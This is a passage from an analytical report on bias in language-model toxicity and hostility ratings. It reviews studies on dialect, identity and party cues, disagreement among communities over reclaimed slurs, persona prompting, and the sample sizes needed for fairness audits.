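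There is good reason to suspect that human labels depend on who seems to be speaking. In the best-known study, from 2019, Maarten Sap and co-authors found that texts with markers of African American English (AAE) were more likely to be labelled toxic in several widely used hate-speech datasets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts this finding. Classifiers trained on the datasets learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive as other tweets. As a remedy, Sap and co-authors tried telling human labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, and the labellers became significantly less likely to call it offensive.

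Okpala and Cheng tried the equivalent with language models by stating the dialect in the prompt, and the models then put AAE tweets in the negative categories even more often. A person who learns that a tweet is in AAE may remember that "ain't" and certain swear words are ordinary among friends. The same information may instead lead a model to draw on whatever else its training text connects with Black speakers. This explanation is a guess, but the result is a reason not to assume that models respond to context as people do.

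In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of dialect with that of a stated identity. They took 3,000 sentences from Twitter, 4chan and Reddit, 600 of them hateful, and made two variants of each for five groups: African American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean. One variant named the speaker's group before the unchanged sentence, as in "The Indian person said". For the other, a small model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the sentence in the group's dialect. Four models then labelled the originals and variants as hateful or not, and the researchers counted how often a variant's label flipped from the original's. The table gives the percentage of labels that flipped for two of the groups.

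| Model | African American, stated | African American, dialect | British, stated | British, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

In every model except the smallest, dialect flipped far more labels than a stated identity did. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in the published version of *Who Speaks Matters*, which used a somewhat different set of models.

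The flips are weaker evidence of prejudice than they first appear. British dialect flipped labels about as often as AAE, and slightly more often in three of the four models. Any rewording changes some labels, and the experiment had no control group of sentences reworded in standard English, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from dialect. Some rewrites also changed the meaning. In one example from Malik and colleagues, the British version turned a wish to shoot children into a call for "a good ol' fashioned British bashing". A model that relabels this as not hateful may be wrong, but it is responding to a milder text. In another 372 cases, the rewriting model returned a refusal instead of a sentence, and the researchers do not report removing these.

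In most of the models, many sentences first labelled hateful were labelled not hateful after the change. Among sentences first labelled not hateful, the African American and Jamaican versions were more likely than the others to be relabelled hateful. Only this second result supports the claim that raters treat Black speakers' harmless posts more harshly.

### Whether the model reacts to the speaker or the wording

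If labels depended on who seemed to be speaking, naming the speaker's group should affect them at least as much as hinting at it through dialect. In three of Malik and colleagues' four models, naming the group had a much smaller effect. The names in Törnberg's study also had small effects. The models may instead be responding to the wording itself. A phrase such as "ain't nobody" may often appear near insults and threats in training text, and it could raise a toxicity score even if the model represents nothing about race.

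The other explanation is that developers have trained models not to react to named groups but have done less about dialect. Okpala and Cheng's result slightly favours this explanation, because naming the dialect would have had no effect if only the words mattered. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments can't separate them.

The courthouse post ranks lower whichever explanation is right, but the answer affects how we should understand the objection. Saying that the rater judges who is speaking suggests something like a prejudiced reader. The evidence fits equally well with a rater that knows one community's way of talking mostly from hostile examples and would make the same mistake about a white author who wrote that way.

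### Languages other than English

A model that works this way should have more trouble with languages that are rarer in its training text. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are built to screen text for harm. Some test cases were pairs that used the same word for different purposes, such as a slur hurled at someone and the same slur used in solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker.

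More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved. Two of the three authors work for an online-safety company, but the test cases are public, so others can repeat the work.

For anyone who audits a feed, their most useful finding is that a system may raise few false alarms in a language simply because it recognises little in that language, whether harmful or harmless. An audit that reports only false alarms would suggest that the system treats those speakers well, even though abuse aimed at them goes unflagged. One system in the test raised false alarms and missed abuse most often in the same language. Lowering its threshold would have caught more abuse but silenced more harmless speakers, and raising it would have done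 the reverse.

In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 models label 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, using six labels such as violence, harassment or not hateful. They also told each model to label the comments as a person with a given identity, such as female or male, Muslim or Hindu, and checked whether the label changed. They found considerable instability, and larger models were not reliably better than small ones. GPT-4o mini reached an F1 of only .42 when told to label as a politician.

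In *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in English on four models. When they told a model that it belonged to a group, such as Muslims or people with a disability, and then that it did not, between 1.7% and 12.4% of its labels changed.

Both experiments show that a few words about identity in the prompt can change the label given to the same text. They varied the labeller's identity, not the author's, so they are not matched-pair tests in the sense used here, and they don't show that a rater would treat a Hindu author in Bangladesh worse than a Muslim one. The Bangla scores also raise a more basic problem. When a rater makes so many errors of every kind, a bias against one group of authors is hard to detect, and Bangla speakers would have reason to object to the ratings even if the errors affected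 all groups equally.

### Party labels and named sources

Political cues can also change a label. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) repeated an experiment that Austrian political scientists had run on human coders. The experiment used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. The researchers inserted the name of one of four parties into each statement, or left the party out, and asked two ChatGPT and two Llama models whether the statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

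Naming the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to label it negative. Human coders had also reacted to these two names. The names of the centre-left and centre-right parties shifted the models' labels but not the human coders'. The effect remained when Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models to disregard the party.

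A shift of this kind is sometimes justified. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." A Green candidate and a Freedom Party candidate would mean very different things by it, and a coder who knows the party will understand the sentence better. Whether the party name should count depends on whether the codebook defines labels by the literal text or by what the author meant, and a platform has to decide this before it can tell whether its rater is biased.

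The party names affected the labels only on some subjects. In a second set of 200 statements, mostly on less divisive topics, the models showed no systematic difference in how they treated the parties. This suggests that a cue about the speaker changes a label when the model has learned to associate a particular view with that kind of speaker. The effect would be likely in posts about a disputed election.

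UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* (2025) describes an experiment by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale at the University of Zurich. They had four models write statements on 24 contested subjects, such as vaccine mandates and climate policy, and then had the same models evaluate all of them, producing 192,000 assessments. When the prompt didn't name a source, the models' evaluations agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. When it attributed a statement to a person from China, every model, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, agreed with the statement less. On subjects such as Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's agreement fell by up to 75%, apparently because the statements differed from the opinions it associated with Chinese authors.

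Malik and colleagues found that a stated identity had little effect in the larger models, but their models judged whether sentences were hateful, while Germani and Spitale measured how far a model agreed with a political claim. Someone's nationality seems more relevant to the second task. Ratings of anti-democratic attitudes probably lie in between, because they concern politics but measure what a post would promote in its readers, not whether the model agrees with it. A platform can avoid the effect of a stated identity by leaving the author's name, party and country out of the prompt, although a post often reveals its author's politics anyway. In Pagan and colleagues' study, the text alone was enough to tilt feed selection towards left-leaning authors.

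In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes varied the group spoken about instead of the speaker. They combined insults, calls to action and the names of 125 groups into more than 1.3 million sentences, including harmless ones for comparison, and ran them through seven moderation systems. For the same hateful phrases aimed at "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 in OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.943 in Mistral's.

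That range is a little misleading, because the systems use their scales differently. Mistral's tool averaged 0.943 for "woke people", but it also averaged 0.943 over all the hateful sentences, so it wasn't especially strict about that group. Comparisons within one system are more informative. OpenAI's tool averaged 0.814 when the target was "Christians", about twice its score for "woke people", while Mistral's averaged 0.970 for "Christians", only slightly above its score for "woke people". Many platforms protect religion but not political opinion, so OpenAI's difference may be deliberate. Still, a platform that switched from one tool to the other would change which groups it protects most, possibly without anyone deciding to.

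The same research shows why raters should not be required to ignore the speaker altogether. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's tool flagged slurs even in sentences that praised the group. Some communities use slurs for themselves with affection, so whether the word is harmless in those posts depends on who is using it. Without information about the speaker, a rater would either flag friendly uses or miss abuse. The objection therefore applies only when a rater scores the same meaning higher because of the speaker's group, not when it uses information about the speaker to interpret the words.

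### Where the biases come from

Training text is the most likely source of most of these biases, though researchers have to infer this from the models' behaviour. A language model learns which words tend to occur together. Vallejo Vera and Driggers reason that if a far-right party's name often appears near reports of discrimination, a model will associate the two and use that association when it labels a statement. Dialect may work the same way. If much of the AAE in the training text came from online quarrels or from people mocking the dialect, its grammar alone would make "angry" a more likely answer.

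Törnberg's results fit this account, because models from nine organisations all leaned the same way on anger, and those organisations draw on much of the same public web. But developers also train some models on the output of other models, which could spread a bias too.

A model also learns its own idea of "toxic" from this text. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, tested nine models on five datasets, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. They asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and compared the answer with the dataset's definition. The closer the two were, the better the model's labels. A better prompt corrected only 34.8% of wrong labels, and it rarely helped when the model had been confident.

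The models did flag fewer texts when given a narrower definition, so a codebook changes a rater's concept without fully replacing it. If a rater's learned concept of a threat includes a certain way of talking, a codebook that never mentions dialect may not change that part.

Human labels are the second source. The labellers of the datasets Sap and co-authors examined were often unfamiliar with AAE, and some may have been hostile to its speakers. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A language model can learn such judgements when a company such as Meta trains it on reviewers' past decisions, or when published datasets are included in its general training text.

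Models don't simply reproduce the biases of the people they learned from. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) compared human labellers with models playing particular kinds of people. Both showed biases, but the biases differed significantly. People and models also react in opposite ways when told a tweet's dialect. A platform therefore can't predict a model's errors by studying those of its former human moderators.

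Developers also tune a model after its initial training, using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its replies. This can remove, reduce or reverse a bias. Törnberg attributes the preference for minority names in hiring to such tuning, which may have overcorrected for a well-known form of discrimination. The explanation is plausible, but Törnberg tested only finished models, and confirming it would require comparing the same model before and after tuning. Tuning could also explain why some models tend to flag any slur, even in a friendly sentence.

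### How well the findings carry over to real feeds

Constructed pairs only approximate how people write. Törnberg applied every feature of AAE from a list wherever the grammar allowed it, whereas many people use a few features in one post and none in the next. A typical post may therefore contain a weaker cue, and the gap may be smaller. But real posts also contain slang, creative spelling and local references, which Törnberg left out and which could confuse a rater further. The results from the tweets in Okpala and Cheng's work agree with those from Törnberg's pairs. Since each method avoids the main weakness of the other, together they make a stronger case that raters tend to be too harsh on AAE than either does alone.

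The bias probably doesn't affect all posts equally. Törnberg's messages were already confrontational, so they could reasonably be labeled either way, and a small effect from dialect could decide the label. Any current model is unlikely to label a recipe in AAE as toxic. The bias would mostly harm people who express anger without threatening anyone, which is common in political speech.

The evidence also comes mostly from the United States. Törnberg chose names that stand out in US voter records and a dialect with a particular US history, and warns that other countries may show different patterns. The figure of +0.091 can't be assumed to hold for Glaswegian English or the French of Marseille. The tests in other languages make it likely that raters misread many communities, but they don't show whether those errors follow local stereotypes.

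A stronger objection to most of these experiments is that they tested outdated models. Malik and colleagues used models from 2024, and most of the models in the Bangla study are also out of date. Törnberg's were much more recent, but newer ones have replaced many of them, and several were small, cheap versions. In Malik and colleagues' test, larger and newer models flipped fewer labels, so today's best models may well have smaller gaps than Törnberg found.

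There are two reasons not to rely on this. Progress has been uneven, as the results for Arabic and Bangla show, and GPT-5 was among the models that found more anger in AAE. Platforms also have to rate enormous numbers of posts, so they have a reason to choose a cheap model over the best one. The researchers who reordered feeds on X used GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. An author is affected by the bias of the model that rates her post, and for most platforms, outsiders don't know which model that is.

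None of these experiments measured the eight anti-democratic attitudes. Toxicity and anger are related but different concepts, and a careful codebook might separate them from the attitudes. But Jia and colleagues' codebook counts emotion towards the scores for all eight, so a rater that mistakes a dialect for anger could score its speakers higher even on support for partisan violence.

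## The case that communities disagree about the right label

In Jia and colleagues' codebook, emotion counts as a sign of all eight anti-democratic attitudes because the codebook's designers decided it should, but the people whose posts are rated might have decided otherwise. A second objection to language-model ratings is that a researcher needs to know the correct rating to call a model's rating biased, and the people concerned often don't agree on one for concepts such as toxicity and hostility. If so, many apparent false alarms are posts on which the model's label matches one group's judgement and the reference label matches another's.

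Nearly everyone would label a recipe harmless and a death threat hostile. The objection concerns the posts in between.

### One post and three sets of labels

Reclaimed slurs, such as "queer", are the clearest case. Outsiders used these words to demean a group, and some of its members now use them for themselves with affection or pride. Suppose a county refuses a permit for a Pride march, and someone posts, "No permit again. Every queer in this county will be on Main Street on Saturday anyway." The writer could be an organiser rallying friends or a hostile neighbour complaining.

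In this example, which uses invented numbers, a platform asks six gay and lesbian residents, six other residents and a language model whether to flag the post as hostile. Nobody knows who wrote it, so the residents answer twice, once assuming the author is gay and once assuming the author isn't. The model receives only the text and answers once.

| Who labels the post | Flags if the author is gay | Flags if the author isn't gay |
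|---|---|---|
| Six gay and lesbian residents | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Six other residents | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Language model | Flag | Flag |

Suppose the author is in fact gay. The model has raised a false alarm if the reference label is the majority vote of the gay and lesbian residents, but it is right if the label is the majority vote of the other residents. If all twelve vote together, they split six to six and there is no reference label. The gay and lesbian residents also disagree among themselves, and the two who flag the post may be old enough to remember people shouting the word at them in the street.

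### What members of the same community said

For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) chose 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here, the slur for gay men). Twenty-one people from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities labelled the posts, with six to nine people per slur. Each person labelled posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. They judged whether the use was derogatory and whom it targeted. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, supposing first that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

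The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement.

| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | .19 | .27 | .33 |
| Report it, if the author is in the group? | .17 | .17 | .20 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | −.06 | .24 | .25 |

Researchers usually want an alpha of about .80. The two coders in Jia and colleagues' study reached .895, but they belonged to one research team and applied a detailed codebook. Their result shows that two colleagues can use the codebook consistently, but not whether the people who wrote the posts would accept the labels.

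However, a low alpha can exaggerate disagreement. Suppose six people label ten posts and answer "report" in 54 of 60 cases, with the six exceptions on six different posts. They nearly always agree, yet alpha is −0.09, because labels this uniform would match just as often by chance. The −0.06 for the n-word may have a similar cause, if most labellers wanted to report most of those posts when an outsider wrote them. The low values for the other questions are harder to explain this way.

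People can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement. Labellers may misunderstand the task or do it badly, which calls for training and quality control. The instructions may be ambiguous, which calls for clearer wording. Or labellers may hold different views of what is harmful, and then somebody has to decide how to accommodate them. Only the third source fully supports the objection. The boundary between the second and third is blurred, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a rule often means taking a side. For example, any rule on whether "queer" counts as hostile in a gay author's post favours some gay readers over others.

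All three kinds probably contributed to the disagreement that Chance and colleagues found. They gave their labellers written definitions but no training. Two labellers interpreted a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one of them connected it with Beyoncé, a difference in knowledge. But interviews with seven of the labellers also revealed differences that no training would remove. One trans interviewee saw the f-word as reclaimed by gay men, and therefore as another group's language. Others said older people mostly used the b-word as an insult, while younger people often used it in a reclaimed way.

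Chance and colleagues then compared the labels with scores from Perspective, Google's older toxicity classifier. For each post, they measured the gap between Perspective's "identity attack" score and the share of labellers who would report the post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when labellers supposed that the author was Black and 0.14 when they supposed otherwise, so the scores matched the labels much better for supposed outsiders. Every post containing the word scored at least 0.40. For the f-word, the gaps were almost equal (0.31 for supposed in-group authors and 0.30 for others). For the b-word, the scores matched the labels slightly better for supposed in-group authors (0.18, compared with 0.22 for others).

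These results are only suggestive. The labellers came from networks for AI researchers, and Chance and colleagues do not claim that they represent their communities. With six labellers, one person's answer shifts the share by 17 percentage points. The study tested no language model, but a model that receives only the text lacks information about who is speaking, as Perspective did. Chance and colleagues oppose having software infer the speaker's identity, because a system that infers people's race or sexuality from their posts could be used for surveillance.

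### How labellers' beliefs affect their labels

Earlier work examined why labellers differ. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (AAE) and five contained swearwords. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including some from a scale that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

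People who scored higher on this scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist. The correlation was −.57, so racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in those ratings. People with higher scores also rated the AAE posts as more racist, but that correlation was only .09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Summaries often present the two findings together, although the first correlation is far stronger.

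Part of the strong correlation is almost true by definition. One of the anti-Black posts played down racism by saying that Italians had once been treated the same way. Someone who thinks racism is exaggerated agrees with the post and is unlikely to call it racist. But a platform that hired this person as a labeller would still be recording a political opinion as a toxicity score.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Conservative labellers rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. The labellers' own race made no detectable difference to how they rated AAE in either study, contrary to what Sap and colleagues had expected. Hiring more Black labellers may therefore do less than hoped to reduce false alarms on AAE.

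In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues found a related effect among 857 Americans who labelled posts about eight groups, such as immigrants and Muslims. Participants gave about 3% more hate labels to posts mentioning a group for each extra point of competence they attributed to it on an eight-point scale, so groups they considered less competent received slightly less protection.

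This evidence supports the objection by confirming that the reference label depends on who is asked. But if some labels differ because the labeller resents Black people, few people would want a rater to give those labels equal weight. A platform therefore needs more than evidence of disagreement to decide which disagreements to respect.

### Keeping every label, or choosing the judges

Sap and colleagues argue that a majority vote is a poor summary of such judgements and suggest that models predict the whole spread of labels instead. For the Pride post, a model would predict that a third of gay and lesbian residents and two-thirds of other residents would flag it if the author were gay.

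Keeping every labeller's rating preserves information that a majority vote discards, but a feed has to put each post in one place. Suppose every labeller gives post A a 2 on a harm scale from 0 to 4, while half give post B a 0 and half give it a 4. Both posts average 2. With a penalty of 0.05 per point, both lose 0.10 from their ranking score, and the disagreement over B has no effect. To account for the disagreement, a designer would need another rule, such as a smaller penalty for posts that divide labellers, and that rule would favour the labellers who see no harm.

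The other way to use the disagreement is to let each reader choose a standard. Chance and colleagues describe some of the difficulties. For example, a setting that hides posts with the n-word also hides reclaimed uses from Black readers who may want to see them. A reader's settings also don't change how often other people see the author's posts.

A platform could instead decide whose judgement counts. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited a group of African American labellers, a group of LGBTQ labellers and a control group of people who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments. On about 12% of the comments, the African American group's average toxicity rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The figure for the LGBTQ group was almost the same.

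The differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out. The odds that the control group would rate a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group, and the control and African American groups did not differ significantly. If a platform switched from one group of labellers to another, its overall toxicity rate would change little, but many individual comments would get different labels. Some of the 12% is chance, because two random groups of five would also sometimes differ by a point. But 71% of the disputed comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the groups' averages matched, so the labellers' backgrounds probably mattered too.

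Large differences in ratings of threats appeared on at most 0.5% of comments. This is weak evidence that people would agree when rating political violence, because news comments seldom contain threats and people easily agree that harmless comments aren't threats.

Letting the group that a slur targets decide the label is reasonable for posts about that group. It does not settle the label when members of the group disagree, as the labellers of reclaimed slurs did. It also gives little guidance on anti-democratic speech, where the people concerned could be the author's community, the targets of the anger or everyone who votes.

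### Asking a model to answer for a group

Recruiting labellers from every community is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried asking a language model to stand in for them. They can tell the model to be a woman and label the post, or ask it how women would label the post. These two prompts can produce very different labels.

In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) compared how closely groups of people agree about what is hateful with how closely those groups agree when a language model plays them. They used tens of thousands of comments that people of known gender, race, religion, politics and sexuality had labelled as hateful or not, and they tested three small open models. They measured agreement between each pair of groups with Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance. The table shows the results for people and for two of the models.

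| Pair of groups | People | Llama 3.1, told to be a member | Llama 3.1, told to predict the other group | Nemo, told to be a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | .649 | .258 | .861 | .678 |
| White and Black | .760 | .512 | .809 | .707 |
| Christian and atheist | .645 | .000 | .732 | .673 |
| Liberal and conservative | .812 | .209 | .710 | .328 |
| Straight and gay | .863 | .550 | .803 | .884 |

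When Llama was told to answer as a member of a group, its simulated groups disagreed far more than real ones do. Simulated Christians and atheists agreed no better than chance, whereas real ones mostly gave the same labels. A platform that used such personas would find conflicts between communities that were largely artifacts of the model. When Llama was asked to predict another group's view, its simulated men and women agreed more than real ones, so it may have understated real differences, as Piot and Parapar warn.

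Nemo is close to the human figures on every pair of groups except liberals and conservatives, where it is far off, and Piot and Parapar suggest that it may be the best calibrated. But a model can reproduce the amount of disagreement between groups without reproducing their labels. When Nemo was told to be a member of a group, its labels agreed with the overall human majority no better than chance, with kappas between −.04 and −.02. Llama's predictions of other groups' labels agreed much better with the labels those groups gave, with kappas between .39 and .51. On this evidence, asking a model to predict a group's labels works better than telling it to be a member of the group, at least with Llama. All three models are small, and current frontier models may behave differently.

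Other tests of personas had similar results. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports that personas improved the classification of hate speech but didn't match the real groups they were meant to represent, and that models flagged too much content with or without personas. Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that personas made models less confident without bringing their labels closer to people's.

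Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for models in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They point out that a platform often wants a group's average view, which one member's label estimates poorly. Suppose 40% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer counts as 1 for yes or 0 for no, so it is far from 0.4 either way, and the average squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Averaging four women's answers reduces it to 0.06. A model that always guesses 0.25 too high has a squared error of 0.0625, so it does about as well as that average.

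Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 comments, each labelled by at least 50 members of the relevant group. They asked GPT models to predict what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. For women, one answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. The models also predicted more accurately than individual people did, including members of the group, who tended to underestimate how many would object.

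Posts commonly get three to five labels each, so this result matters in practice, but it holds only under limited conditions. On a second dataset, the model's error grew as the group became more specific and was generally larger for less common groups. Letting a model reason before it answered sometimes made its answers worse, apparently because it began applying a rule of its own instead of estimating what people would say. Human predictors also beat most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would disagree about. A model can estimate each group's average well because the groups agree on most comments, and still fail on the comments where they disagree.

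Four women and the model are equally accurate on one post by squared error, but their errors affect feeds differently. Over hundreds of posts by one community, the random errors of small panels mostly cancel out. A model that guesses 0.25 too high on every post lowers the whole community's exposure, so it is less fair than the panels to the people who wrote the posts.

Amin and colleagues add that some decisions need the participation of the people affected, even if a model accurately estimates their views. A gay resident whose post was downranked could reasonably object to being told that a model had predicted what gay residents would think.

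### Errors on anyone's standard

Raters can be tested for bias even if every label is a matter of opinion. Any standard that depends only on what a text means, whether strict or lenient, must give two texts with the same meaning the same score. A rater that scores them differently therefore departs from that standard on at least one of them, whichever community set it. So matched-pair tests don't need reference labels, and disagreement about how strict to be can't explain the higher toxicity ratings for AAE.

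The argument shows that at least one score is wrong, but not which one. The right score could be the one for the standard version, the one for the AAE version or neither, and choosing it raises the same disagreement between communities. The argument also works only if both versions mean the same thing, and the meaning of a reclaimed slur can change with the speaker.

Someone could also judge posts by their wording as well as their meaning. Sap and colleagues found that people who believe in a single correct English rated swearing as slightly more offensive. A platform could adopt such a standard, but it would have to state in its codebook that posts lose points for their grammar, and few platforms would want to publish that.

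A plainer mistake involved a post used by Chance and colleagues, which said that smoking twenty cigarettes at once was insanity. The post used a British slang word for cigarettes that is also a slur for gay men. Perspective's identity-attack score was 0.70 higher than the share of labellers who would report the post if its author were gay. No community regards that sentence as an attack on gay people. A current language model would probably recognise the slang, but it could make the same kind of mistake with a local expression that is rare in its training text.

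Disagreement between communities can explain many disputed ratings of reclaimed slurs, swearing and angry protest. It can also explain why some moderation tools rate insults to "woke people" as seriously as insults to Christians and others don't. More testing won't settle these cases, because the platform has to choose a standard and defend it. Disagreement doesn't explain why a model penalizes posts for their dialect or gets a post's meaning wrong.

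Both kinds of problem can affect the same post. People in the courthouse town might reasonably disagree about whether "Nobody leaves that courthouse until every vote is counted" is a threat, but neither answer justifies a higher score when the woman writes "Ain't nobody leavin'" instead.

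## Why some biases stay unknown, and whether they can be found in time

Researchers could test how raters treat "Ain't nobody leavin'" because linguists had already described the grammar of African American English (AAE). If people in a town share a way of talking that nobody has described, auditors can't build a similar test for it, and a rater could lower those people's posts in the feed for years without anyone noticing.

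### Features that nobody has named

A matched-pair test changes one cue, so someone has to think of that cue first. Auditors usually start with race, gender and religion because law and earlier research have made those divisions prominent, but a rater's errors may not follow them. Any wording or typing habit that often appeared near hostility in the training text could raise a score, such as a local nickname for an official or the use of capitals. Some features may matter only in combination, and few auditors have time to test all 190 possible pairs of twenty yes-or-no features.

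Models can also form biases that no list of human prejudices would contain. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ from one another. The models ended up giving the groups very different tasks and were less fair than human participants. The pattern was worse in newer and larger models. Wu and colleagues draw on an explanation from psychology, in which someone who gets a good early result with one group keeps choosing that group and never learns that the others would have done as well.

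A rater that scores each post separately has no early results to learn from, so it could not acquire a bias this way. That would change if a platform put the rater's past decisions into the prompt or trained the next model on them.

### Unknown authors and shared mistakes

An auditor could look for bias without naming a cue by comparing the rater's errors on real posts from different communities. This requires the platform to know who belongs to which community, which it seldom does, because people don't list their dialect or congregation in their profiles. Software could guess from their posts, but this carries the risk of surveillance that Chance and colleagues raise. The guesses would also probably be least accurate for communities whose language the software handles badly, which are the communities the audit most needs to cover.

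An auditor checks the model's ratings against reference labels, which can contain the same mistakes. If the labellers and the model all mistake "nobody leaves" for a threat, the test counts the model's rating as correct.

A platform can make this worse by letting labellers see the model's answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people produced more than 7,000 labels, some after seeing a language model's suggestion. The suggestions did not make people faster, but people often adopted them and felt more confident. When the researchers scored models against labels made with suggestions, F1 for some labels was as much as 0.56 higher than against labels people made alone. If a company's reviewers approve the rater's decisions and the company later uses those approvals as reference labels, it is partly testing the rater against itself.

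Other research on disagreement between models and people is more reassuring. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by whether two human coders agreed on them, then compared language models with a third coder. Agreement between model and coder was much lower on the texts that had divided the first two, so unclear texts or codebooks probably caused much of the disagreement. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) similarly found, across four datasets and three models, that disagreement among the labellers predicted a model's agreement with them better than their demographic group did.

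*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found no difference between labeller groups on two datasets. On a third, a model given a few examples disagreed with 38% of Black labellers' labels and 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups.

These comparisons group posts by who labelled them, but the concern about feeds is bias based on who wrote them. A rater could agree equally well with Black and white labellers over a whole dataset and still be too harsh on the few posts in AAE. A small effect of dialect is also most likely to change the label when a post is unclear. If a rater's errors on one community's unclear posts all went in the same direction, attributing them to ambiguity would hide the bias.

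### How many posts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor knows every author's community and has perfect labels. The test set contains 500 posts, and one community wrote 25 of them, or 5%. Of all the posts, 21% deserve a flag, which is close to the share of ratings above 1 in Jia and colleagues' test. At that rate, about five of the community's posts deserve a flag. If the rater misses 40% of the community's posts that deserve a flag, but 20% of everyone else's, it misses only about one more post than it would if the rates were equal. Its overall recall drops from 0.80 to 0.79.

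Looking at the five posts separately helps little. In about a third of such tests, a rater with a true miss rate of 40% would miss at most one of the five and appear to treat the community like everyone else. In about a quarter, a rater with a true miss rate of 20% would miss two or more and appear biased.

Auditors commonly want a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The usual formula for comparing two rates p₁ and p₂, with average p, gives the number of posts needed from each group:

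n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 0.2 and 0.4, n is just over 81, so the auditor needs 82 posts from each group that deserve a flag. About 1% of all posts (5% × 21%) come from the community and deserve a flag, so the auditor has to collect about 7,800 posts. The table shows how this number changes with the question.

| What the auditor compares | Relevant posts needed from the community | Posts in all |
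|---|---|---|
| Miss rates of 20% and 40% | 82 | 7,800 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold because the auditor tests 20 communities | 156 | 14,900 |
| The same as the first row, for an attitude found in 1% of posts | 82 | 164,000 |
| False-alarm rates of 5% and 20% | 76 | 1,900 |

False alarms are easier to check because most posts are harmless. The third row matters for attitudes such as support for undemocratic practices, which were about that rare in Jia and colleagues' data.

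These figures assume that the auditor compares equal numbers of posts from the community and from everyone else. A random sample contains many more posts from everyone else, so their miss rate can be estimated more precisely, and about 39 posts from the community are enough for the first comparison. Finding those 39 still requires a random sample of about 3,700 posts. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) provides methods for groups of unequal size because auditors had little guidance on them.

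In a small enough group, no result can be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes. For example, suppose a rater misses 40% of hostile posts overall, and the test set contains three hostile posts by members of one community. Even if the rater misses all three, chance would produce that result 6.4% of the time (0.4³), above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

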